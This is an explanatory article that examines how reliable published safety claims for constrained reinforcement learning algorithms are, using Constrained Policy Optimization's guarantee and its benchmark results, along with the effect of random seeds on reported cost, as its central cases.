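# How reliable are published safety claims for reinforcement learning algorithms?

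## What a safety claim says and what could make it wrong

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, now nearly always a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task. Over thousands or millions of episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. A run is one complete training from scratch. Each run involves chance. For example, the network starts with random weights, and the agent samples its actions at random while it explores. A single number, the seed, fixes these random choices. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with quite different policies.

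Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some errors would do damage. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that can break if the torque exceeds its limit even once, a drone that must stay within a band of altitudes, and a treatment policy that must respect a maximum dose. Papers tend to claim either that an algorithm keeps harmful behaviour below a set limit or that the total excess harm during learning grows slowly. To interpret either claim, a reader needs to know how the researchers counted the harm and what evidence supports the count.

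### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

Most of this work starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and the action. A CMDP adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events, and a limit d on how much cost is acceptable. The problem is then to

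maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward in an episode and J_C(π) is its expected total cost in an episode. "Expected" means averaged over everything random: the starting position, noise in the environment, the agent's own sampled actions. Constraint satisfaction is the usual name for the claim that a policy's cost stays within the limit.

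The example throughout is a simulated robot that has to cross a room with hazard zones. It comes from Safety Gym, a suite of test tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The robot gets reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it. The hazards are circles on the floor that don't physically affect the robot, but each step inside one has a cost of 1, while every other step has a cost of 0. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and has a new random room layout. A limit of d = 25 means that the robot may be in hazards for at most 25 steps per episode, on average. Ray and colleagues left the choice of limit to the system's designer and used 25 in their own experiments.

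Ray and colleagues argue for keeping a separate cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward. They say that a small penalty produces an unsafe agent, that an agent trained with a large one may learn nothing, and that the designer cannot calculate beforehand which penalty matches the safety requirement. More recent evidence partly supports them. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below a set height. Ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but the right penalty varied a great deal from task to task, and they saw no clear way to pick it in advance.

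### What "safe" can mean

The CMDP limits an average, and an average is only one of the things a designer might want to limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven formal versions of the constraint in common use, and risk measures add more. Writing C for the number of unsafe steps in one episode, these are the versions that matter most for the robot:

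| What the claim limits | Formula | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | At most 25 unsafe steps per episode on average |
| Chance of a bad episode | P(C > 25) ≤ 5% | At most one episode in twenty goes over 25 |
| The worst tail | CVaR_0.1(C) ≤ 25 | The costliest tenth of episodes average at most 25 |
| Every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | No episode goes over 25 |
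| Every step | P(C = 0) = 1 | The robot never enters a hazard |

(CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance: the average over the worst given fraction of outcomes, here the worst 10%. The 5% in the table is only an illustration.)

A robot that never enters a hazard passes all five tests, but passing the test on average cost is very weak evidence of passing the others. For example, a policy could keep the robot in a hazard for all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty, avoid hazards completely in the other thirty-nine, and have an average cost of exactly 25.

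Two policies can have the same average cost but very different worst episodes. Suppose a steady policy clips the edge of a hazard for ten steps in every episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of an erratic policy that stays clear of hazards in 90 episodes out of 100 and spends 100 steps in them in each of the other ten. Both policies have an average cost of 10, which is well under the limit, so both satisfy the CMDP. The steady policy never has a bad episode, and the worst tenth of its episodes also averages 10. The erratic policy has a bad episode one time in ten, and its worst tenth averages 100, four times the limit.

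Whether the steady policy is the safer one depends on the harm. If a single step in a hazard is enough to destroy the robot, the quantity to limit is the chance that an episode contains any unsafe step, which is another of the versions that Wachi and colleagues list. By that standard the erratic policy is safer, because it fails in only a tenth of episodes, while the steady one fails in all of them.

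A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode can stand in for a limit on the chance of an unsafe episode, but it has to be very strict. Every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so the chance of an unsafe episode can never exceed the average number of unsafe steps. To guarantee a chance of at most 10% this way, a designer would have to set the average limit at 0.1 instead of 25. That limit is sufficient but far from necessary, because the erratic policy meets the 10% target with an average a hundred times larger. Mestres and colleagues use the same inequality to move from one kind of constraint to the other, and they point out that the two are not equivalent.

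Trained policies do show the gap between average and tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies from several standard algorithms for 100 episodes each and measured both quantities, with the same d = 25 and the same 1,000-step episodes. One task was nearly the same as the robot in the room. On it, policies from Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm with a theoretical bound on how far cost can exceed the limit, had an average cost of 19, but their worst tenth averaged 139. On a box-pushing task, policies from a method that penalises the tail directly had an average cost of 20, and their worst tenth averaged 204. Both sets of policies also earned very little reward, so the robots were not useful despite their low average cost.

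These samples are small, with three runs per result and ten episodes behind each run's tail figure. The gap also isn't universal. On simulated running and hopping tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept even the worst tenth under 25. The size of the gap seems to depend on the task, and readers can't determine it from the average alone.

### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

A safety claim also needs to specify when it applies. Many papers report the cost of the final policy, which is the relevant figure if training happens in a simulator and only the final policy is used in the real world. If the robot learns in a real room, the cost of every training episode matters. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this stricter requirement as J_C(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy used during that episode. The requirement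 still limits only each policy's expected cost, so a single episode may exceed d.

Safety during learning requires some prior knowledge, since otherwise no untried policy could count as safe. Vignola and colleagues' proof assumes a rough model of how the robot moves, with a known bound on the model's error. It also assumes that at least one policy stays below the limit, with some margin, under every kind of motion the rough model allows, and it sets further conditions on the noise and the smoothness of the motion. These assumptions may be reasonable for a robot with a decent simulator, but the guarantee still depends on someone supplying them.

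Ray and colleagues proposed measuring safety over a whole run by the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps taken. In the example, the limit corresponds to a rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. They trained their simpler robots for ten million steps, so a run that kept exactly to the limit would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. They acknowledge that the cost rate doesn't distinguish a run that alternates between episodes of cost 0 and episodes of cost 50 from one that holds steady at 25.

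### How a Lagrangian method enforces the limit

Swings of that kind are a known habit of the most common family of algorithms in the field. A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price on cost. It trains the policy to maximise

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ, never negative, is the amount of reward the agent gives up for each unit of cost. The algorithm does not know the right price in advance, so it adjusts λ as training goes on:

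λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)),

with a small step size η. When cost is above the limit the price goes up, and when cost is below the limit the price comes down.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, and the robot has found a shortcut that earns 12 extra points of reward but takes 20 steps through a hazard. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut is worth 12 − 10 = 2 points, so training favours it. If the measured average cost is 45, the update gives λ = 0.5 + 0.01 × (45 − 25) = 0.7. The shortcut is then worth 12 − 14 = −2 points, and training begins to favour the detour. If the cost then drops to 15, two updates lower λ to 0.6 and then 0.5, and training favours the shortcut again.

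Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace this oscillation to the update rule. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, so it lags behind the policy's current behaviour, and policies produced during training frequently break the limit. In theory, a single correct value of λ would solve the constrained problem, but finding it can be as hard as the original learning problem, so most users let the algorithm adjust it.

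The update also depends only on the average cost. The steady and erratic policies both have J_C = 10, so the update lowers the penalty on cost by the same amount for each, even though the erratic policy has episodes at four times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming add that with neural networks, the method does not guarantee that even the average meets the limit. It pushes cost towards the limit, but whether cost gets there has to be measured.

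### Three kinds of support

Some claims rest on a theorem. Theorems about learning often concern regret, which is the total amount, over all episodes, by which the policies fell short of the best safe policy's reward or went over the cost limit. Definitions differ on whether safe episodes may offset unsafe ones, a distinction that Müller, Alatur and colleagues stress in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). A theorem holds for every task that meets its assumptions, which no experiment can show, but it describes an idealised algorithm and its guarantee may carry conditions. Under the bound in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), for example, the total excess cost stays almost constant however long learning continues, but only with high probability and once the number of episodes is large enough.

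Working code can differ considerably from the idealised algorithm. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps any safety violation small throughout training. The proof requires a minimum number of sample episodes before each policy update, and that minimum grows with the number of adjustable parameters in the policy, which is large for a neural network. They state that their experiments met neither this condition nor the one on step size. They also report that the policies were safer in practice than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is a good reason to have tried the method, but the evidence that the humanoid stays above its height limit comes from training it and counting violations.

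The most common support for a safety claim is a count of failures in simulation, and its strength depends on the number of episodes and what counts as a failure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a demanding standard. It counts an episode as safe only if every state in it meets every constraint, and it tests each method on 10,000 episodes, 1,000 for each of ten seeds. The number of episodes matters when failures are rare. If 100 episodes pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence). After 10,000 clean episodes with a single policy, the rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The result also depends on which policy is tested. The paper tests one saved version from each run, chosen using short evaluations during training, and this may not be the final version.

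The third and rarest kind of support is a check by people other than the authors. The terms for such checks are used inconsistently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls a result "robust" if it holds with new code on the same data and "replicable" if it holds with the same code on new data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) defines replication as another team writing its own code from scratch. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that the Association for Computing Machinery uses the term for a check by a different team with a different experimental set-up.

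A rerun trains the same code again, usually with new seeds, and can expose a lucky result. A reimplementation uses new code, written from the algorithm's published description and tested on the same task. It can expose errors in the original code or choices missing from the paper, which a rerun would repeat. A rebuilt environment uses new code for the test task, and can show that a result depended on a quirk of the original simulator. A claim may pass one of these checks and fail another, so "independently confirmed" means little unless the check is named.

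Pineau and colleagues cite a count covering 255 machine learning papers, not specifically on safety, in which 63.5% of the results were reproduced. The figure was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who expect their results to be reproduced may be more willing to help, so the help itself may not explain the whole difference. The difference still suggests that many papers leave out information that others need to reproduce the results. Few researchers have much reason to look for what is missing, because reimplementation is slow and, as Pineau and colleagues note, negative findings are harder to publish than positive ones.

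A safety claim can fail in several places. There may be too few seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark that trained every method with 20 seeds, the margin of error on the final score was about 40% of the average with three seeds and 22% with five. Even identical configurations can give different results when retrained, as *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) warns of its own driving task. The code may contain implementation choices that change the result but aren't part of the published algorithm. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) found significant differences between programs that supposedly ran the same algorithm. The settings, especially the cost limit, may favour one method. The environment may have quirks, and the metric may hide the episodes that matter by averaging over them. The assumptions of a theorem may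 not hold for the program that ran, which is roughly what Ray and colleagues suspected when CPO exceeded its limits in Safety Gym.

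## A guarantee that failed a later benchmark: Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved the theorem behind CPO and claimed "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". This means that every policy the algorithm produces during training should have an average cost within the limit or slightly above it. In one passage they omit "near" and write that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. They contrast it with Lagrangian methods, which in theory meet the limit only once training has settled.

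Two years later Joshua Achiam, the paper's first author, helped test CPO on the new Safety Gym tasks, and it exceeded the cost limit on nearly all of them. The theorem could still be correct, because it permits almost any cost at the settings people use, and the code only approximates the algorithm that the theorem describes.

### What the theorem promises

CPO is a trust-region method, which means it restricts how much the policy's behavior can change in one update. Among the policies this allows, it looks for the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. The estimates come from data that the current policy collected, so CPO in effect assumes that a new policy would visit the same states as the old one. But a policy that steers the robot slightly further left will reach other parts of the room, perhaps including a hazard that the old policy never came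 near.

The theorem limits the error from that assumption. For a single update,

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where:

- J_C(new) is the expected total cost of the new policy, with later costs discounted.
- γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. A cost t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its value, so with γ = 0.99 a cost 100 steps away counts for about 0.37.
- d is the cost limit.
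- δ is the size of the trust region. It caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently the two policies choose actions, averaged over the states that the old policy visits.
- ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and then going back to the old policy.

Everything after d is slack, the amount by which the new policy's cost may exceed the limit. To derive it, Achiam and colleagues first show that if two policies' actions differ a little at each step, the states they visit can differ by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times as much. Multiplying by ε converts the difference in states into a difference in cost per step, and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) converts that into a difference in total cost. A standard inequality then bounds the difference in actions by √(δ/2). The slack doesn't accumulate from one update to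 the next, because each update starts from the current policy's own cost.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the slack is about 1,400ε. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total can be at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out no possible cost once ε reaches about 0.07. A single state is enough to make ε that large, for example one at the edge of a hazard where the new policy is seven percentage points more likely than the old one to spend a step inside. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the slack about 5,600ε and the maximum total 200, so there the bound rules out no possible cost once ε reaches about 0.036.

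This is a worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller, but then the evidence for safety has to come from experiments. A smaller trust region would tighten the bound, but it would have to be far smaller. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, keeping the slack down to 5 would take a δ about 800 times smaller than 0.01. Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would meet the limit exactly by penalizing every change in the policy. They set it aside because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1, and they offer CPO as a practical replacement.

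### From the theorem to the code

The theorem assumes that the program solves each update exactly. That is too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so the actual program works as follows:

1. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of data. From the batch it estimates the policy's average cost and how small changes to the parameters would affect reward and cost.
2. It replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. This gives a much simpler problem, which it solves with a further approximation to avoid inverting a very large matrix.
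3. It checks the proposed step against the estimated limits. If the step breaks them, it shortens the step and checks again, a procedure known as a backtracking line search.
4. If no policy in the trust region meets the approximated limit, it ignores reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers cost.

The line search can detect errors from the approximations in the second step but not a misleading batch, because it uses the same batch and the same assumption about which states the new policy will visit. Achiam and colleagues included the recovery step because they expected the program to produce some policies above the limit. Their theorem doesn't cover how many updates the recovery will take.

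"Constrained Policy Optimization" adds a margin of safety to compensate. A second network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the task). The algorithm adds this probability to the cost and applies the limit to the sum. Since the sum is never smaller than the true cost, a policy that keeps the sum within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

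The program's safety also depended on how heavily it discounted the more distant future when estimating an action's effect on cost, a setting that doesn't appear in the bound. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to discount more heavily, because otherwise the program badly overestimated how fast cost would change and took unsafe steps. They chose the setting by trying three values.

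It's hard to say which approximation does the most harm. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses the same approximations in a newer algorithm and compares the predicted effects of updates with the actual ones. In that comparison, the quadratic formula overestimates the KL divergence, so the steps are smaller than necessary. Smaller steps make the updates more cautious, so the cost estimates are a more likely source of harm.

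### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a large circle but has to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. A simple moving point and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. They trained five runs per algorithm for the point robot and ten for the others, more than the 2019 test used.

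The main comparison was with a Lagrangian method built to be as close to CPO as possible, with the same trust region and failure predictor. It adjusted its multiplier gradually, while CPO calculates a new one at every update. CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit in all five experiments. The Lagrangian method usually reached the limit eventually, but overshot it on the way. In the ant's Circle task, its cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run, and then rose sharply because the multiplier adjusted too slowly.

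They also compared CPO with fixed penalties. In the same ant task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost gave a policy with a very high cost, and a penalty of 5 gave one that never learned to earn reward. CPO found a workable trade-off without anyone having to choose the penalty.

These results support the claim for the tasks tested, with two reservations. First, the evidence consists of learning curves averaged over runs, so half the runs could be above the limit even when the average is at it. Ray and colleagues later described the comparison as qualitative. Second, most of the curves show the cost plus the failure predictor's addition, because that was the quantity the program controlled. Achiam and colleagues also ran CPO without the predictor and reported that the true cost still came close to the limit.

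### The 2019 test

Ray and colleagues trained CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of d = 25 and three seeds each. The tasks combine three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) with three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two densities of hazards. They compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore the limit, and with a Lagrangian version of each.

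To average over such different tasks, they expressed each result relative to PPO. A return of 1 means the same reward as PPO. A violation of 0 means the average cost is within the limit, and a violation of 1 means it exceeds the limit by as much as PPO's does. For example, in a task where PPO ends with a cost of 75, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 55.

| Algorithm | Return, all tasks | Violation, all tasks | Violation, Point | Violation, Car | Violation, Doggo |
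|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the two Lagrangian methods removed 97% or more. CPO earned two to three times as much reward as they did, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. With the Doggo robot, CPO was slightly less safe than PPO, which does not constrain cost. But CPO extends TRPO, and it cut TRPO's excess cost with Doggo by about 30%. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo safe mainly because they failed to learn the task, with returns of 0.0 and 0.054.

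Ray and colleagues say their finding on Lagrangian methods contradicts the 2017 result. They blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They know the algorithm well, but they didn't run an experiment to isolate the errors, so their explanation is untested. It also doesn't explain why TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses similar approximations, still met the limit.

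The way each method sets the multiplier may explain the difference. Suppose that every CPO update leaves cost 12 higher than the program predicts. An update meant to bring cost to 25 then brings it to 37. The next update is meant to reduce cost by 12, but the same error cancels the reduction, so cost stays at 37 indefinitely. A Lagrangian method in the same position keeps raising its multiplier until measured cost falls to 25. Carrying the multiplier over from one update to the next, which made the Lagrangian method overshoot in 2017, would then also correct a persistent error. This explanation is an inference from the two update rules, and these experiments did not test it.

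The test has several limits, and some of them favour CPO's defenders:

- Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results may not be the best that each algorithm can do.
- They left out the failure predictor. No other method had it either, so the comparison was even, but they did not test the full 2017 program. The predictor adds a margin that might have reduced the excess. Against this, CPO had come close to the limit without it in 2017.
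- They used smaller batches. Each CPO update for the point and car robots relied on 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. In 2017 the point robot's batches held 50,000 steps of much shorter episodes, which comes to at least 750 episodes. If cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50, an average over 30 episodes is typically off by about 9, which is a lot against a limit of 25.
- They measured the plain total of cost over 1,000 steps, while the theorem concerns a discounted total.

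Three seeds per task is also a small number, but it is unlikely to explain the result, because each algorithm's overall figure comes from 54 runs and the gap between 0.593 and 0.026 is large. It matters more for individual tasks, where one bad run in three can push the average above the limit.

### What later benchmarks found

Later tests mostly confirm that CPO exceeds the limit in tasks with randomly placed obstacles. They also show that the implementation used heavily affects how far it goes over, and that Lagrangian methods are less reliable than they looked in 2019.

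In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared three implementations of CPO on a rebuilt set of Safety Gym tasks. One came from their own library, SafePO, which they had checked line by line against existing code. The others came from OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and the RL-Safety-Algorithms library. The table gives CPO's average cost as a multiple of the limit, which was again 25, so anything above 1 is a violation.

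| Task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 1.75 | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Car, goal | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| Point, buttons | 1.61 | 3.01 | 3.25 |
| Point, goal | 1.10 | 1.99 | 2.05 |

All twelve results are above the limit, so the failure isn't a bug in one program. But the costs and rewards differ widely between implementations. On the point robot's button task, OpenAI's code had nearly twice SafePO's cost and about six times its reward. RL-Safety-Algorithms had the highest cost of the three and almost no reward. A reader who knows only that a paper tested "CPO" can't tell which of these results to expect.

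The same study includes six running and swimming tasks in which cost depends on the robot's speed. SafePO's version of CPO met the cost limit in all six, while OpenAI's version exceeded it in three and the RL-Safety-Algorithms version in one. These six tasks have no randomly placed obstacles, and Ji and colleagues link the problems in the other tasks to those tasks' randomness.

They also ran SafePO's algorithms on 20 navigation tasks. CPO exceeded the limit on 12, with costs of up to four times the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian, its closest equivalent, also exceeded it on 12, while PPO-Lagrangian did so on six. The clear 2019 ranking of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which both build on TRPO, had largely disappeared. CPO's cost also swung less widely around the limit during training than PPO-Lagrangian's did, which is the kind of advantage Achiam and colleagues had claimed for it.

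CPO's failures are harder to attribute entirely to new and harder tasks because five of the 20 tasks are versions of Circle, with the same basic layout as in 2017. Achiam and colleagues had reported that the point robot's cost on Circle followed the limit almost exactly. In SafePO it ended at 1.74 times the limit, and CPO broke the limit with four of the five robots. SafePO used a different simulator, settings and limit, so it did not repeat the original experiment, but its results suggest that the original result depended on more than the choice of task.

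*On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of the OmniSafe library, shows the same pattern. CPO's average cost was above 25 on all eight navigation tasks, ranging from 29 to 49, and below 25 on all six speed tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian was also above 25 on six of the eight navigation tasks, but mostly by less, with a mean cost of 29 compared with CPO's 40. Much the same team produced both sets of results, so this is weaker confirmation than a separate group's result would be.

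Converted to the 2019 scale, CPO's OmniSafe results average a violation of about 0.16 and a return of about 0.27. In 2019, CPO had a violation of about 0.36 and a return of about 0.9 with the same two robots, on a slightly different set of tasks. The newer version therefore has a smaller violation but loses most of the return, a tradeoff more like that of the 2019 Lagrangian methods than that of the 2019 CPO.

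In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), a separate group at Carnegie Mellon University, set a much harder target, a cost limit of zero for every algorithm. They built all the algorithms on the same TRPO code and ran two seeds per result. Neither CPO nor the Lagrangian methods reached zero, so the useful comparison is how much of TRPO's cost each one removed. When a point robot had to reach a goal among eight hazards, CPO removed 57% of the cost and TRPO-Lagrangian removed 66%. When a three-jointed robot arm did the same task, CPO removed only 7% and TRPO-Lagrangian removed 91%. The arm trained with CPO kept most of its reward, while the one trained with TRPO-Lagrangian lost about 70%.

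Zhao and colleagues describe this as CPO maintaining reward at the expense of safety, especially with complex robots, and say that it matches the 2019 findings exactly. Their numbers give weaker support to the claim about complex robots. CPO also removed only 19% of the cost for a swimming robot with two joints, and they found no clear trend with complexity across the algorithms. The theorem gave no useful guarantee here either. With Zhao and colleagues' settings of δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the slack is about 1,980ε, and the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.05.

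In the most recent evidence, the CPO policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested in 2026 met the limit on average cost in a goal task but earned very little reward. With suitable code and settings, CPO seems able to keep its average cost down even among random obstacles, but a user can't determine from the theorem whether a particular version will.

Later papers describe the guarantee in very different ways. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) says CPO is theoretically guaranteed to nearly satisfy its constraints throughout training, much as the original abstract did. *ProSh* (2025) states that methods of this type give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training, and that the accuracy of their bounds depends heavily on the size of the trust region. *CSPO* (2026) says the guarantees hold only under idealised assumptions and notes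 that the practical versions are sensitive to approximation errors. All three descriptions are defensible because the bound is valid but too loose to rule out an unsafe policy, though only the last two give a reader reason to check the constraint cost.

Researchers also continue to build on CPO. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from CPO's update. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the straight-line and quadratic approximations but changes the cost estimate used in them, on the view that underestimating cost leads the agent into unsafe states.

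## The same algorithm trained with different random seeds

Most of the CPO results above come from two or three runs per task. Someone who trained the same code on the same task with other seeds could get a quite different cost. Researchers first measured this variation for reward, and their studies also supply most of the statistics needed to judge a safety claim.

### Studies of reward

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test comparing the averages gave p = 0.0016, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur only 0.16% of the time if there were no real difference. By the usual standard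 of p < 0.05, someone could have published the better group's results as an improvement on the worse group's.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the groups will differ much more in some splits than in others, so this example shows that such a result can happen but not how often. Henderson and colleagues also pointed out that papers commonly make the problem worse by averaging fewer than five runs or by reporting only the best few of several runs.

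Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often such false differences occur. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG, another standard algorithm, on the same HalfCheetah task and tested whether the groups differed. Any difference the test found was false, because every run came from the same algorithm. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. With five runs per group, a version of the t-test gave one slightly more often. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, gave one about 10% of the time, and Colas et al. advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

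Small samples also hide real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. After five runs each, the average rewards were 3,523 and 4,905, but the runs varied so much that a t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They calculated that with this much variation, a test with five runs each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and a test with ten runs each would miss it 19% of the time. When they used ten runs each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

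Researchers can use the same calculation to plan how many runs they need, but it requires an estimate of the variation between runs, which small pilot studies tend to underestimate. In one example, a five-run pilot that underestimated the variation by 40% would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 were necessary.

To check published results, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small sets of five, ten or 20 runs, the numbers used in the original papers. The published scores, which are medians over the 26 games, were often far too high or too low. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher.

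Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median score requires 50 to 100 runs, while many researchers believed that 20 or 30 were enough. Few groups have the computing power for that many. Five runs on the full-length version of the benchmark, which has 50 or more games, take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They therefore recommend publishing a margin of error and replacing the median with a steadier average, the interquartile mean.

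Some false findings came from the choice of score rather than from chance. Most papers report performance at the end of training, but the paper on the CURL algorithm used a protocol close to reporting the best score reached during training. CURL's published results were better than those of another algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's protocol, DER did far better than CURL.

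### Twenty seeds on safety tasks

None of these three studies measured cost, but *CRAX* did, in the seed study mentioned in the first section. It trained eight methods on the easiest version of eight tasks, using 20 seeds for each method on each task, for a total of 1,280 runs of 500 million steps each. Seven of the methods are designed to limit cost, and the eighth is plain PPO.

For each method and task, they calculated a 95% confidence interval around the average final result, then divided half its width by the average so that tasks with different scales could be compared. They averaged these percentages over the eight methods and over both reward and cost. The resulting margin was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. With a 40% margin, a measured average cost of 20 is compatible with a true average anywhere from 12 to 28, so the true average could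 be above or below a limit of 25.

The drop in the margin from three seeds to five seems to come more from the formula than from the runs. Student's t, the usual formula for small samples, multiplies the standard deviation of the runs by 2.48 for three runs and by 1.24 for five, because three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. If the team used this formula, both margins imply a standard deviation of 16% to 18% of the average. The margin would then be about 12% with ten seeds and 8% with 20.

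The margin differed greatly between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. With ten seeds, it was about 5% for a point robot that had to reach goals or run in a circle. It was about 30% when the same robot had to push a block, when a six-legged robot had to walk with some feet off the ground, and when a two-legged robot had to step around hazards. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

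On two tasks, block pushing and one with a robot arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, but the next 17 differed from them, which a reader could not have known from the three-seed interval. If results followed a bell curve, three runs of one method would agree that closely only about one time in 30. Such agreement is much more likely when most runs succeed and a few fail completely, because the first three may all be successes.

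*CRAX* uses ten seeds for its main results because each seed beyond the fifth narrows the interval only slightly. Ten is a sensible number for estimating an average, but the paper's percentage combines reward with cost, so it doesn't show how much cost alone varies. The percentage also becomes very large when an average is close to zero. On the six-legged task, one method earned an average reward of only 0.4, compared with 16.8 for PPO, so even a trivial difference between its runs is a huge percentage of its average.

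### Why safety claims suffer more than reward claims

Suppose that five runs of an algorithm end with average costs of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60, under a limit of 25. Their mean is 22, so a results table would list the algorithm as safe, even though one run produced a policy with more than twice the permitted cost. If the measure were reward, one bad run would be disappointing, but the average would still roughly describe what a user could expect. A safety limit determines whether each policy is acceptable, and an average below the limit can hide a policy that exceeds it.

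With fewer seeds, the reported result would depend on whether they included the bad run. There are ten ways to pick three of these five runs, and none gives an average close to 22. Four leave out the run at 60 and give an average between 10 and 15, which looks comfortably safe. The other six include it and give an average between 25 and 32, at or above the limit.

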